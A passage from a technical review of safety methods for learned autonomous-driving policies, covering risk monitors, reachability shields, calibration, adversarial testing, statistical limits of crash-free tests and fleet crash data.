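In the second half of training, the average drive lasted 24.88 with the full system and 23.25 with a plain deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, without a predictor. These times appear to be in seconds. The total reward per drive was 24.19 with the full system and 22.60 with the plain DQN.

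The comparison doesn't isolate the predictor's effect, because plain DQN also lacks the language model's suggestions. Wu and colleagues did not test a version that lacked only the predictor. The closest version they tested replaces the small language model with a conventional classifier, and its drives lasted 24.39. Their learning curves show a single training run for each version.

They do not report a collision rate either, but the drive lengths imply a minimum. A drive ends at a collision or after 40 seconds. If the lengths are in seconds, the full system's average of 24.88 means that at least 38% of its drives ended in a collision. For plain DQN, the minimum is 42%. Some of those collisions may have come from exploration, but the predictor clearly did not prevent most of the danger.

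### Measuring the room to escape

The estimates so far concern the path that the car intends to take. Cui, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *iPrism*, measure how many other paths the car still has. Their threat measure compares the car's escape room, which is the range of positions and movements it could reach over the next few seconds without a collision, with what it would have if a particular road user were absent:

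threat from one road user = (room without that road user − actual room) ÷ room on an empty road

Suppose the car would have 100 units of room on an empty road but has only 40 in the current traffic. If removing a van would increase this to 70, the van's threat is (70 − 40) ÷ 100 = 0.3. The combined threat from all traffic is (100 − 40) ÷ 100 = 0.6, and it reaches 1 when the car has no room left.

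The individual scores can miss a danger. If two lorries block the same escape route, removing only one frees no room, so each has a threat of 0. The combined score includes the lost room, and Cui and colleagues use it to train their controller.

That controller is a reinforcement learning policy. It earns reward for keeping the combined threat low and for making progress, and loses reward each time it intervenes. It takes three camera images as input and can override another driving agent by braking or, in one type of scenario, accelerating. Calculating the threat takes 0.61 seconds, which is too slow for an emergency, but the trained controller can choose an action without that calculation in 0.012 seconds.

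Cui and colleagues tested an existing driving agent, Learning by Cheating (LBC), in simulated emergencies based on common American crash types. They ran 1,000 variations of each type below. The last three columns show how many of LBC's crashes each controller prevented.

| Scenario | LBC crashes | iPrism | Braking on time to collision | Controller trained without the threat measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
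| Car cuts in from behind | 519 | 252 | 0 | 3 |
| Car ahead cuts in | 170 | 167 | 0 | 3 |
| Car ahead slows down | 118 | 103 | 108 | 102 |
| Car approaches from behind | 770 | 282 | Not reported | Not reported |

When another car cut in, most of the improvement came from the threat measure. Time to collision was useless there because it covers only vehicles in the car's path, but it worked slightly better than iPrism when the car ahead slowed down. iPrism also prevented between 61% and 86% of the crashes of a second driving agent, which it had not trained with, in the first three scenarios.

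Cui and colleagues trained the controller on one variation of each scenario and tested it on all the variations. This tests whether the controller can handle a faster or closer cut-in, but not a different kind of emergency. They also calculated the final crash total by subtracting the prevented crashes from LBC's total, so it isn't clear whether they counted new crashes that the controller caused.

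The reported lead time calls for more caution. Before a crash, the combined threat stayed above zero for an average of 3.69 seconds, compared with 0.83 seconds of warning from time to collision. But the researchers calculated the threat from the other vehicles' actual future paths, which a car on the road can't know. They also counted any threat above zero as a warning. In Argoverse, a dataset of ordinary driving, an alarm with that threshold would have sounded about half the time.

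### Why most alarms are false

Any monitor for rare events has this problem, even a very accurate one. Suppose a monitor checks the car once a second, and 1 check in 100,000 comes just before a crash that braking would prevent. These rates are invented, and real crashes are probably much rarer. One million checks, or about 278 hours of driving, then include 10 that come just before such a crash. The table compares two alarm thresholds.

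| Threshold | Dangerous moments caught | Safe moments that trigger an alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| High | 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 7% |

At the low threshold, the monitor correctly classifies 99% of safe moments and 99% of dangerous ones, yet 999 of every 1,000 alarms are false. The car would brake needlessly about 36 times an hour. At the high threshold, the car would brake needlessly about once every three hours, but the monitor would miss 2 of the 10 crashes.

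The better threshold depends on how bad a crash is compared with a needless stop. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad, the low threshold prevents 9,900 units of harm but causes 10,000, so the car would be slightly better off without the monitor. The high threshold misses more crashes, but it is much better here because it prevents 8,000 units of harm and causes only 100.

RiskMonitor's results with UniAD show the same effect. With the threshold set to catch half of the collisions, 67.5% of its alarms were correct in NeuroNCAP and 31.3% on nuScenes. More of its NeuroNCAP alarms were correct because 46% of those test samples were collisions, compared with 8% on nuScenes. The published figures imply that it was more prone to false alarms in NeuroNCAP, raising them in about 20% of safe moments, compared with about 10% on nuScenes. On a real road, the share of collisions would be far smaller than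 in either test.

A needless stop can cause a crash, and not only in the middle of a left turn. Cui and colleagues found that braking made things worse when another car was approaching fast from behind, so they let the controller accelerate in that scenario.

Engineers can reduce the harm from false alarms by matching the response to the risk, such as easing off the accelerator at a low estimate and braking hard only at a high one. They can also require several alarms in a row before the car responds. At ten checks a second, waiting for three alarms adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres. CIMRL avoids some stops by choosing another path, but a false alarm can still make the car abandon a good path for a worse one.

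### Checking a lane change with a formal shield

A formal shield doesn't estimate a probability, so it has no false-alarm rate of this kind. In *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) distinguishes methods by the strength of their guarantees. Reward penalties and Lagrangian cost limits guarantee nothing about a particular drive. Probabilistic methods keep the chance of a violation below a stated bound. Methods with hard guarantees rule out violations if the model is correct.

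Krasowski's shields check a trained policy's actions while the car is driving. They use reachability analysis, which calculates every position a vehicle could reach within a given time. Checking the policy in advance for every possible traffic situation is impractical, and engineers would have to repeat the check after every update.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and the policy proposes a 3-second move into the left lane. The only vehicle in that lane is 60 m behind, travelling at the speed limit of 35 m/s. A simplified shield would check the move as follows:

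1. **Find every position the other vehicle could reach.** If it obeys the speed limit and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it will travel between 69 m and 105 m in 3 seconds. The shield calculates this range for each moment of the lane change.
2. **Find the positions the car itself would occupy.** At a steady 30 m/s, it travels 90 m. A real shield adds a margin for errors in steering and speed.
3. **Look for an overlap at each moment.** In the worst case, the other vehicle closes the gap by 15 m, which leaves 45 m after 3 seconds. The two never overlap.
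4. **Check that the car is still safe afterwards.** If the car brakes hard just after changing lanes, the vehicle behind must have room to stop.
5. **Accept or replace the action.** If the move passes every check, the car carries it out. If not, the shield uses a fallback that has already passed, such as staying in its lane.

Step 4 matters because a lane change can be free of collisions for 3 seconds and still make one unavoidable in the fourth. The required gap comes from a formula that Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, also uses:

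required gap = (speed behind)² ÷ (2 × braking behind) + reaction time × speed behind − (speed ahead)² ÷ (2 × braking ahead)

With no reaction time and both vehicles braking at 8 m/s², the required gap is 1,225/16 − 900/16, or about 20 m. The car has 45 m, so the shield accepts the lane change. But the result depends on several assumptions, and the table shows what happens when one of them is wrong.

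| What is really true | Gap after 3 s | Required gap | Is the move safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 45 m | 20 m | Yes |
| The other driver speeds up at 2 m/s² | 36 m | 49 m | No |
| The other driver takes 1 s to react | 45 m | 55 m | No |
| The other vehicle can brake at only 5 m/s² | 45 m | 66 m | No |
| The sensors underestimate its speed by 5 m/s | 30 m | 44 m | No |

The shield would accept the lane change in all five cases, because its calculations use the assumptions in the first row. It guarantees that the car will be safe if those assumptions hold. If the sensors miss the other vehicle, the shield has no reachable positions to check.

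More cautious assumptions make the guarantee cover more situations, but they restrict the car. If a shield assumes that any oncoming driver might speed up or swerve, standing still may be the only action it can verify as safe at a busy junction. Krasowski suggests including more traffic rules in the check to make it less conservative. For example, assuming that other cars stop at red lights would leave the car more room to move, but the guarantee would then fail if someone ran the light.

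Her shield for city driving handles lane changes and junctions, and she tested it on recorded traffic from three German intersections. She notes that the shield would need to account for pedestrians and cyclists, include all urban traffic rules and run faster before it could work on real roads.

### Can a shield hide a poor policy?

Wang built a shield for highway driving that corrects an action instead of rejecting it. It tracks the safety margin, which is the actual gap minus the required gap, and limits how fast the margin can shrink. With Wang's default setting, a 10 m margin can shrink at up to 30 m/s, but a 1 m margin at only 3 m/s. The permitted rate approaches zero as the margin does, which keeps the gap from falling below the required one. The shield then finds the acceleration and steering closest to the policy's choice that satisfy this rule and others for lanes, speed and tyre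 grip.

Wang calls the result "legal safety" because the guarantee assumes that other drivers follow the traffic rules. If another driver cuts in illegally and no action satisfies every constraint, the shield relaxes some of them and restores a safe gap as soon as it can. Wang also assumes that following drivers react instantly and that all vehicles brake equally well, and acknowledges that the model of sideways movement is not a strict worst case.

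The tests used recorded traffic from German highways. Wang trained one agent without the shield and two with it, then tested those two with the shield on and off.

| Agent | Collided, shield on | Collided, shield off | Arrived, shield on | Arrived, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without a shield | Not tested | 3.1% | Not tested | 83.4% |
| Trained with a shield | 0% | 29.3% | 93.2% | 47.7% |
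| Trained with a shield and a penalty for corrections | 0% | 4.3% | 88.1% | 90.0% |

The second agent appears to be the best driver of the three when the shield is on, but it is by far the worst without it. It had learned to rely on the shield's corrections, which had always prevented the consequences of its mistakes.

The policy's behaviour without the shield matters, even though only the combined system will ever drive, because the shield's assumptions don't always hold. When another driver breaks the rules or a sensor fails, the shield may not recognise the danger, and the car's safety then depends on the policy.

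Wang's penalty is a better answer because it teaches the policy to choose actions that the shield doesn't need to change. It deducts reward in proportion to the size of each correction. The penalty almost eliminated the difference from the agent trained without a shield, but the agent arrived less often when the shield was on. In a second simulator, SUMO, where other vehicles react, the penalty helped even with the shield on, raising the agent's arrival rate from 68.8% to 82.4%. The agent trained without a shield arrived in 88.0% of drives.

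Developers can also reveal the problem by reporting how often a safeguard intervenes and how the policy performs without it. Booher and colleagues trained CIMRL's policy with its risk filter on, as Wang's agents were trained with the shield, but do not report a test with the filter off.

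## How far can the reported safety be trusted?

A crash-free test puts a probable upper limit on a policy's crash rate, and more drives give a lower limit. A policy that fails on a share p of its drives has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n drives without a failure. For p = 26% and n = 10, that chance is about 5%, so ten successes in ten drives can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 26% at 95% confidence. SafeDreamer's perfect arrival rate in MetaDrive came from a test of ten drives.

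In general, the highest failure rate that a test without failures leaves open is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Drives without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A tester needs about 3,000 drives without a crash to support a limit of one crash per thousand drives, or about 4,700 drives if one crash occurs. A good policy can easily fail such a test. If its true crash rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 drives without a crash.

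These figures assume that every drive has the same chance of failure, that the outcomes are independent, and that the test drives are a random sample of the driving the policy will do. In simulator tests, the outcomes are often not independent. If 500 drives reuse 50 traffic scenes, and the scene largely determines whether the car crashes, the test provides little more evidence than 50 independent drives would, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.6% to about 6%.

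The bound also applies to one trained policy, not to the algorithm that produced it. If five training runs of an algorithm all produce safe policies, up to 45% of further runs could still produce unsafe ones. Many comparisons between algorithms in this field use five runs or fewer.

Road deaths are so rare that testers count miles instead of drives. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of one per 100 million miles, the chance of driving m miles without one is exp(−m/100,000,000). This chance falls to 5% at about 300 million miles, so a fleet must drive that far without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. If it has one fatal crash, it must drive about 474 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the software does not change during testing and that the test routes are typical of where the cars will drive.

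In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used a slightly higher human fatality rate and arrived at 275 million miles. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. In *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, Song, Hu and colleagues also consider it impractical to find all the relevant dangers by driving until they occur. Their examples of real accidents include a robotaxi that underestimated the risk from a partly hidden cyclist and another that drove through temporary barriers into a construction pit.

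### When a 10% risk means 10%

A collision-risk monitor needs a different kind of check because it gives probabilities. It is calibrated if its probabilities match how often collisions happen. Of the moments it rates at 10% risk, about 10% should end in a collision. Testers check this by grouping many forecasts of similar risk and comparing each group's predicted risk with its actual collision rate.

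Suppose a monitor rates 1,000 moments:

| Predicted risk | Moments | Collisions | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 5 | 25% |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual shares, weighted by the number of moments in each group. Here it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × 25 = 1.4 percentage points. For rare events, the gap in each group is more informative than this average. It is small here even though the monitor predicts only half the true risk in the moments it rates safest, which contain 18 of the 31 collisions.

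Calibration alone is also not enough. A monitor that assigned every one of these moments a risk of 3.1% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to brake.

Training a collision predictor on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, as SARAD does, can leave its risk scores poorly calibrated. If only 1% of real moments are unsafe, a situation that the network scores at 50% has a true risk of about 1%. The scores need to be adjusted for the real rate of unsafe moments before they can be used as probabilities.

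*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) tested this kind of correction on networks that predict safety from camera images. The tests used a simulated racing car, a simulated pole balanced on a cart, and a small physical car called a Donkey Car. "Safe" meant staying on the track, keeping the pole nearly upright or staying in the right-hand lane, so the study doesn't cover collisions. Some of the networks predicted safety directly from recent images. Others used a world model to forecast future images, then predicted safety from those.

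The networks were trained on balanced data, and their scores were corrected using separate data that showed how the scores related to actual outcomes. For one network that predicted the racing car's safety 180 steps ahead, this correction cut the calibration error from 13.9 percentage points to 0.9. For the same type of network on the Donkey Car, predicting 90 steps ahead, the error fell from 28.0 points to 7.5.

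The racing-car network's predictions were well calibrated but not sharp. In yes-or-no predictions at 180 steps, it classified 54% of the unsafe outcomes as safe. A version with a world model misclassified 36%.

Mao and colleagues also used conformal prediction, a statistical method, to calculate margins of error for groups of predictions. The margins were meant to contain the true calibration error at least 95% of the time, and on test data they did so in 96% to 99% of cases. The average margin for the racing car was 9 percentage points. With that margin, a predicted risk of 1% could mean a true risk anywhere from 0% to 10%, a range far too wide for checking a limit of one crash per thousand drives.

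The guarantee behind these margins holds only if new data resemble the data used to calculate them. To see what happens when they don't, the researchers tested their safety classifier on 500 images very different from its training images. These were forecasts from the world model, with the blur and distortion that build up over a long prediction. The table shows how often the classifier labeled an unsafe image as safe.

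| System | Ordinary images | Distorted forecasts | Distorted forecasts, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.4% | 52.8% | 7.1% |
| Cart and pole | 0.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Donkey Car | 2.7% | 18.3% | 9.2% |

On the racing car, a classifier that was almost perfect on ordinary images did no better than chance on the unsafe ones once they were distorted. The adaptation in the last column makes several altered copies of each image, for example by changing the contrast or rotating it slightly. It then adjusts the classifier, without new labels, until its predictions for all the copies are confident and consistent. This helped greatly with the racing car but only a little with the cart and pole.

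This matters for any planner that checks predicted futures for danger, as several driving world models do. But the distorted images don't represent new weather or unfamiliar roads, and Mao and colleagues say their adaptation handles visual distortion, not new kinds of manoeuvre. They measured the classifier's errors on these images but not its calibration, and an adaptation that rewards confidence could make the probabilities less reliable even as it improves accuracy.

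### Disturbed observations

A driving policy can have a perfect test record and still depend on accurate sensor readings. SRPL's tests with random laser noise showed part of this dependence. Random errors mostly occur at harmless moments, so a harder test introduces errors when they do the most damage.

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced CARRL, which trains a driving policy against a second learning agent that can slightly alter the car's observations, but only a few times per drive. This opponent earns reward only when the car crashes, so it learns to wait for critical moments. The car makes an unprotected left turn in the traffic simulator SUMO and controls only its acceleration. It observes its own speed and heading, and the positions and movements of up to six nearby vehicles.

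CARRL alternates between training the driving policy and training its opponent. The opponent acts so rarely that disturbed moments would make up a tiny part of the policy's experience, so CARRL stores them separately and draws half of each training batch from them. It also uses a Lagrange multiplier to penalise the policy if its response to a disturbed observation differs too much from its response to the true one.

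The table gives the share of drives that ended in a collision at three strengths of disturbance. DARRL is an earlier method that trains against constant disturbances.

| Method | Undisturbed | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 82.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 3.7% | 31.8% | 50.5% | 61.3% |
| DARRL | 18.3% | 51.8% | 57.8% | 65.2% |
| CARRL | 0% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 38.7% |

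Wei and colleagues report that CARRL reduces collisions by at least 22.66% compared with the baselines. This figure is the percentage-point difference between collision rates of 61.33% and 38.67% under strong disturbance, a relative reduction of 37%. Under weak disturbance, the relative reduction is 88%. Without disturbance, CARRL, PPO and another method all had no collisions, so there is no reduction from the best baselines.

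PPO's result is the most useful warning in the table. It passed the undisturbed test perfectly but crashed in four out of five drives under the weakest disturbance. A larger undisturbed test would not have revealed this weakness.

CARRL was safer partly because it drove more slowly. On undisturbed drives it averaged 11.0 m/s, compared with PPO's 13.0 m/s. But speed can't explain all of its safety, because under strong disturbance CARRL crashed much less than SAC-Lagrangian at nearly the same average speed.

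The test also favors CARRL, because it had trained against the same type of opponent. In a second test, Wei and colleagues removed the limit on how often the opponent could act. Compared with a version trained specifically for these constant disturbances, CARRL had a 26.83% lower collision rate but also a 6.5% lower success rate. They also varied the traffic density, and CARRL kept its lead in both lighter and heavier traffic. This is reasonable evidence that CARRL's policy generalizes beyond the exact conditions it trained in, at least for a single junction and for errors of this general kind.

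It isn't clear how many test drives the table covers. The paper describes five training runs with 500 test drives each, or 2,500 in total. An average over 2,500 drives must be a multiple of 0.04%, but CARRL's success rate under weak disturbance is listed as 96.33%, which isn't a multiple of 0.04%. It would fit an average over three runs. Having fewer drives would hardly affect a gap as wide as the one between CARRL and PPO, but it would make the undisturbed test weaker evidence of a very low crash rate.

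### New towns and bad weather

A policy can perform worse in new surroundings even if every sensor works. In *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy in one CARLA town, at night in heavy rain and fog, and transferred it to two other towns.

The method is designed to keep the policy's preferred actions, the road users it attends to, and its uncertainty the same in the old and new surroundings. During training, the agent explores less when its critics disagree or its observations are unclear, which is closer to RACER's caution than to ORAC's optimism.

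In Town02, the first new town, the full method reached its destination in 85.0% of drives and had 0.005 collisions per kilometre. The two comparison versions reached it in 72.1% and 80.3% of drives, with 0.007 and 0.006 collisions per kilometre. In Town05, where the policy had no further training, it succeeded in every drive and had no collisions.

The conference slides don't give the number of test drives, so readers can't tell how much of these results is due to chance. To distinguish 0.005 from 0.007 collisions per kilometre with reasonable confidence, each version would have to drive about 12,000 km. A collision rate of zero is even harder to interpret. If the Town05 test covered 100 km without a collision, the true rate could still be 0.03 per kilometre, six times the rate in Town02.

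The policy also succeeded more often in Town05 than in the town where it trained (100% compared with 91.2%). Perhaps Town05 was easier. A policy trained from scratch there would have shown how difficult the town was. The overall driving score is about 94 in two towns but 214 in Town02, with no explanation of the different scale.

When Uddin and colleagues removed the transfer step in a separate comparison, the driving score in Town02 fell from 214.3 to 194.1, but the listed collision rate stayed at 0.006 per kilometre. The evidence that this step makes driving safer, rather than better in other ways, is therefore weak. Uddin and colleagues leave moving from simulation to real cars for future work.

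### Making rare dangers common

CARRL's opponent produces crashes quickly, but the resulting crash rate doesn't measure how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. To estimate that from the test, a tester has to use importance sampling, which means knowing how much more often each danger occurs in the test than on the road and correcting for the difference.

Suppose an oncoming driver speeds up sharply in 1 of 10,000 left turns, and the policy crashes in 20% of those turns and in no others. The true crash rate is 1 in 50,000. In 1,000 ordinary test turns, the tester would almost certainly see no crash.

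Now suppose the simulator makes the other driver speed up in half of the test turns. In 1,000 turns, the policy crashes about 100 times. Each of these crashes counts for much less than one, because the event was 5,000 times as common as on the road:

weight = probability on the road ÷ probability in the test = 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002

The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00002, which is correct. Estimating it as precisely from ordinary turns would take about 5.6 million turns. CollisionPro's training used the same correction.

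The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated tests, if every situation that can lead to a crash on the road has some chance of appearing in the test and the tester knows how likely each situation is in both settings. If the simulator never lets a pedestrian step out from behind a van, the estimate leaves out the crashes this would cause, and weighting the test results cannot correct for them.

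If a situation is possible but extremely rare in the test, the estimated crash rate is still unbiased, but most tests will miss the situation and give a rate that is too low, while an occasional test will include it and give one that is far too high. Testers therefore also need to check how much the estimate varies.

Choosing which dangers to make common is the hard part, because traffic involves many vehicles over many moments. Feng and colleagues trained neural networks to make that choice in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). The surrounding vehicles learn from recorded traffic, and the networks learn when one of them should endanger the car under test.

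Most moments in traffic are uneventful, and such a network learns nothing from them. Feng and colleagues removed these moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together, so they call the method "dense". They then tested a physical automated car on a highway track and an urban track, with simulated vehicles around it. They report that the method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

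These tests estimate how often a car would crash in the traffic model, so their results apply to real roads only as far as the model matches real traffic. If simulated drivers run red lights half as often as real drivers do, the estimated rate of the resulting crashes will be too low by half, however many tests the researchers run. To address this problem, Yan and colleagues trained a traffic simulator to reproduce ordinary driving and the real frequency of crashes and near misses (*Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism*, 2023).

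Testers use a stand-in model of the car to choose which dangerous situations to test. If the car under test behaves differently from the model, testing may also be inefficient, because it may rarely include the situations that give that car trouble. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Dense Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines several stand-in models and adjusts the combination to the car under test, using overtaking scenarios.

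Neither ORAC nor SafeDreamer has a published test of this kind. Such a test would suit both, because their papers report averages from tests too small to contain many rare events.

### Trials on physical vehicles

A simulator can't show how a policy performs with real tyres, delays and sensors. Researchers have tested a few risk-limited policies on physical vehicles, but only in small trials.

In *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function* (2021), Ma, Chen and colleagues tested a trained policy on a Changan CS55, a full-size production car. A control barrier function limits how much a safety margin may shrink over time. Wang's shield applies this kind of limit on the road, but Ma and colleagues applied theirs during training. At their starting setting, a margin of 10 units may shrink to no less than 7.3 over three steps.

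In a simulated six-lane intersection, this approach reduced violations of the safety distance by 74% compared with constrained policy optimization. The measure is the total of how far the car intruded into the safety distance around other vehicles, so it isn't a collision rate.

The physical car drove through a smaller, two-lane intersection in nine test cases, three each for turning left, going straight and turning right. It slowed down, waited, sped up or steered around other vehicles, depending on the case. The paper gives no speeds for these runs. A computer simulated the other vehicles and sent their positions to the car. This kept everyone safe, but it also meant that the car's sensors never had to detect another vehicle.

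Even if all nine runs were free of collisions, that result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%, and even this estimate assumes a random sample, whereas these cases were hand-picked. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method still violated constraints. They also note that it predicts other vehicles' behavior with a fixed model, while real drivers are less predictable.

In *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a learned risk estimate to decide how strict a safety guard should be. They first trained an agent in CARLA to choose how far ahead to plan, from 0.5 to 4 seconds, reasoning that drivers plan over shorter times when danger is close. A second network learned to predict the agent's planning time from the surrounding traffic, and a shorter time counts as a higher risk. The risk runs from 0% to 100%, but it is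 a rescaled planning time, so a risk of 80% does not mean an 80% chance of a crash.

When the estimated collision risk is high, the guard overrides the driving policy more readily. In dense simulated traffic on three lanes, the trained system had no collisions, while plain SAC had a collision rate of 27.5%. But systems using guards with a fixed strictness also had no collisions after training, so the guard itself accounts for the difference in safety. The learned estimate mainly made the driving less cautious. The car averaged 12.7 m/s, compared with 11.9 to 12.5 m/s with the fixed guards, and its guard intervened slightly less often.

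The researchers then put the system on a full-size car on a closed 430-metre test road in Shanghai, linked to simulated traffic. The car changed lanes and overtook. Yang and colleagues plot its speed, steering and acceleration over time, but they don't report the number of trials or a collision rate. The trial shows that the software can run a real car, but not how often that car would crash.

Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) do report the failures in the most recent trial, *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies in a simulated car race and transferred them without further training to a tenth-scale car. The reward increases with the square of the throttle and has no collision penalty, but a crash ends the drive and forfeits all later reward.

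One policy learned by overtaking race cars from behind, and the other by driving against the flow of the race and avoiding oncoming cars. Both observe 170 distance readings across a 90-degree view ahead. The researchers ran 10 trials on the physical car at 1 m/s, about walking pace, with another car approaching an intersection from the right, the left or head-on. The baseline is a conventional planner that recalculates its path as it drives. The table shows the share of collisions each method avoided.

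| Method | From the right | Head-on | From the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 70% | 10% | 60% |
| Trained by overtaking | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Trained against oncoming cars | 80% | 60% | 70% |

If each percentage comes from 10 trials, the advantage over the planner is a single trial for approaches from either side. The head-on advantage is larger, with six collisions avoided instead of one, but a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The difference between the two trained policies, six against three, could easily be luck.

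Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the planner's poor head-on result to its slower calculations, which take 13.2 milliseconds compared with 0.2 for the trained network. But if both cars were moving at 1 m/s, they would come only 2.6 cm closer in 13.2 milliseconds. The planner's simplified model of the car and short planning horizon, which allowed it to run in real time, seem a more likely cause. Even at walking pace, the best policy crashed in 2 to 4 of every 10 trials.

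### The scale of evidence from a driverless fleet

Safety claims about cars on public roads rest on much longer distances. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers trips by Waymo's driverless taxis through January 2025. The researchers, who work for Waymo, took the crashes from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, and compared them with human crash rates for similar vehicles and roads in the same places.

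At intersections, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer vehicle-to-vehicle crashes with reported injuries than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Across all crash types, their rates of reported injuries, airbag deployments and suspected serious injuries were also lower than human drivers', and the differences were statistically significant.

A comparison with human drivers depends on how well the benchmark matches the cars' routes and how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo also updated its software over those miles, so the rates cover several versions of the system rather than one fixed policy. The study does not test ORAC or SafeDreamer, so it doesn't show how either would drive on a road.

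Even 56.7 million miles is too short a distance to establish the rate of fatal crashes. A fleet that averaged one fatal crash per 100 million miles would have a 57% chance of driving that far without one. Waymo's cars have since passed 100 million miles, but the same hypothetical fleet would still have a 37% chance of driving 100 million miles without a fatal crash.
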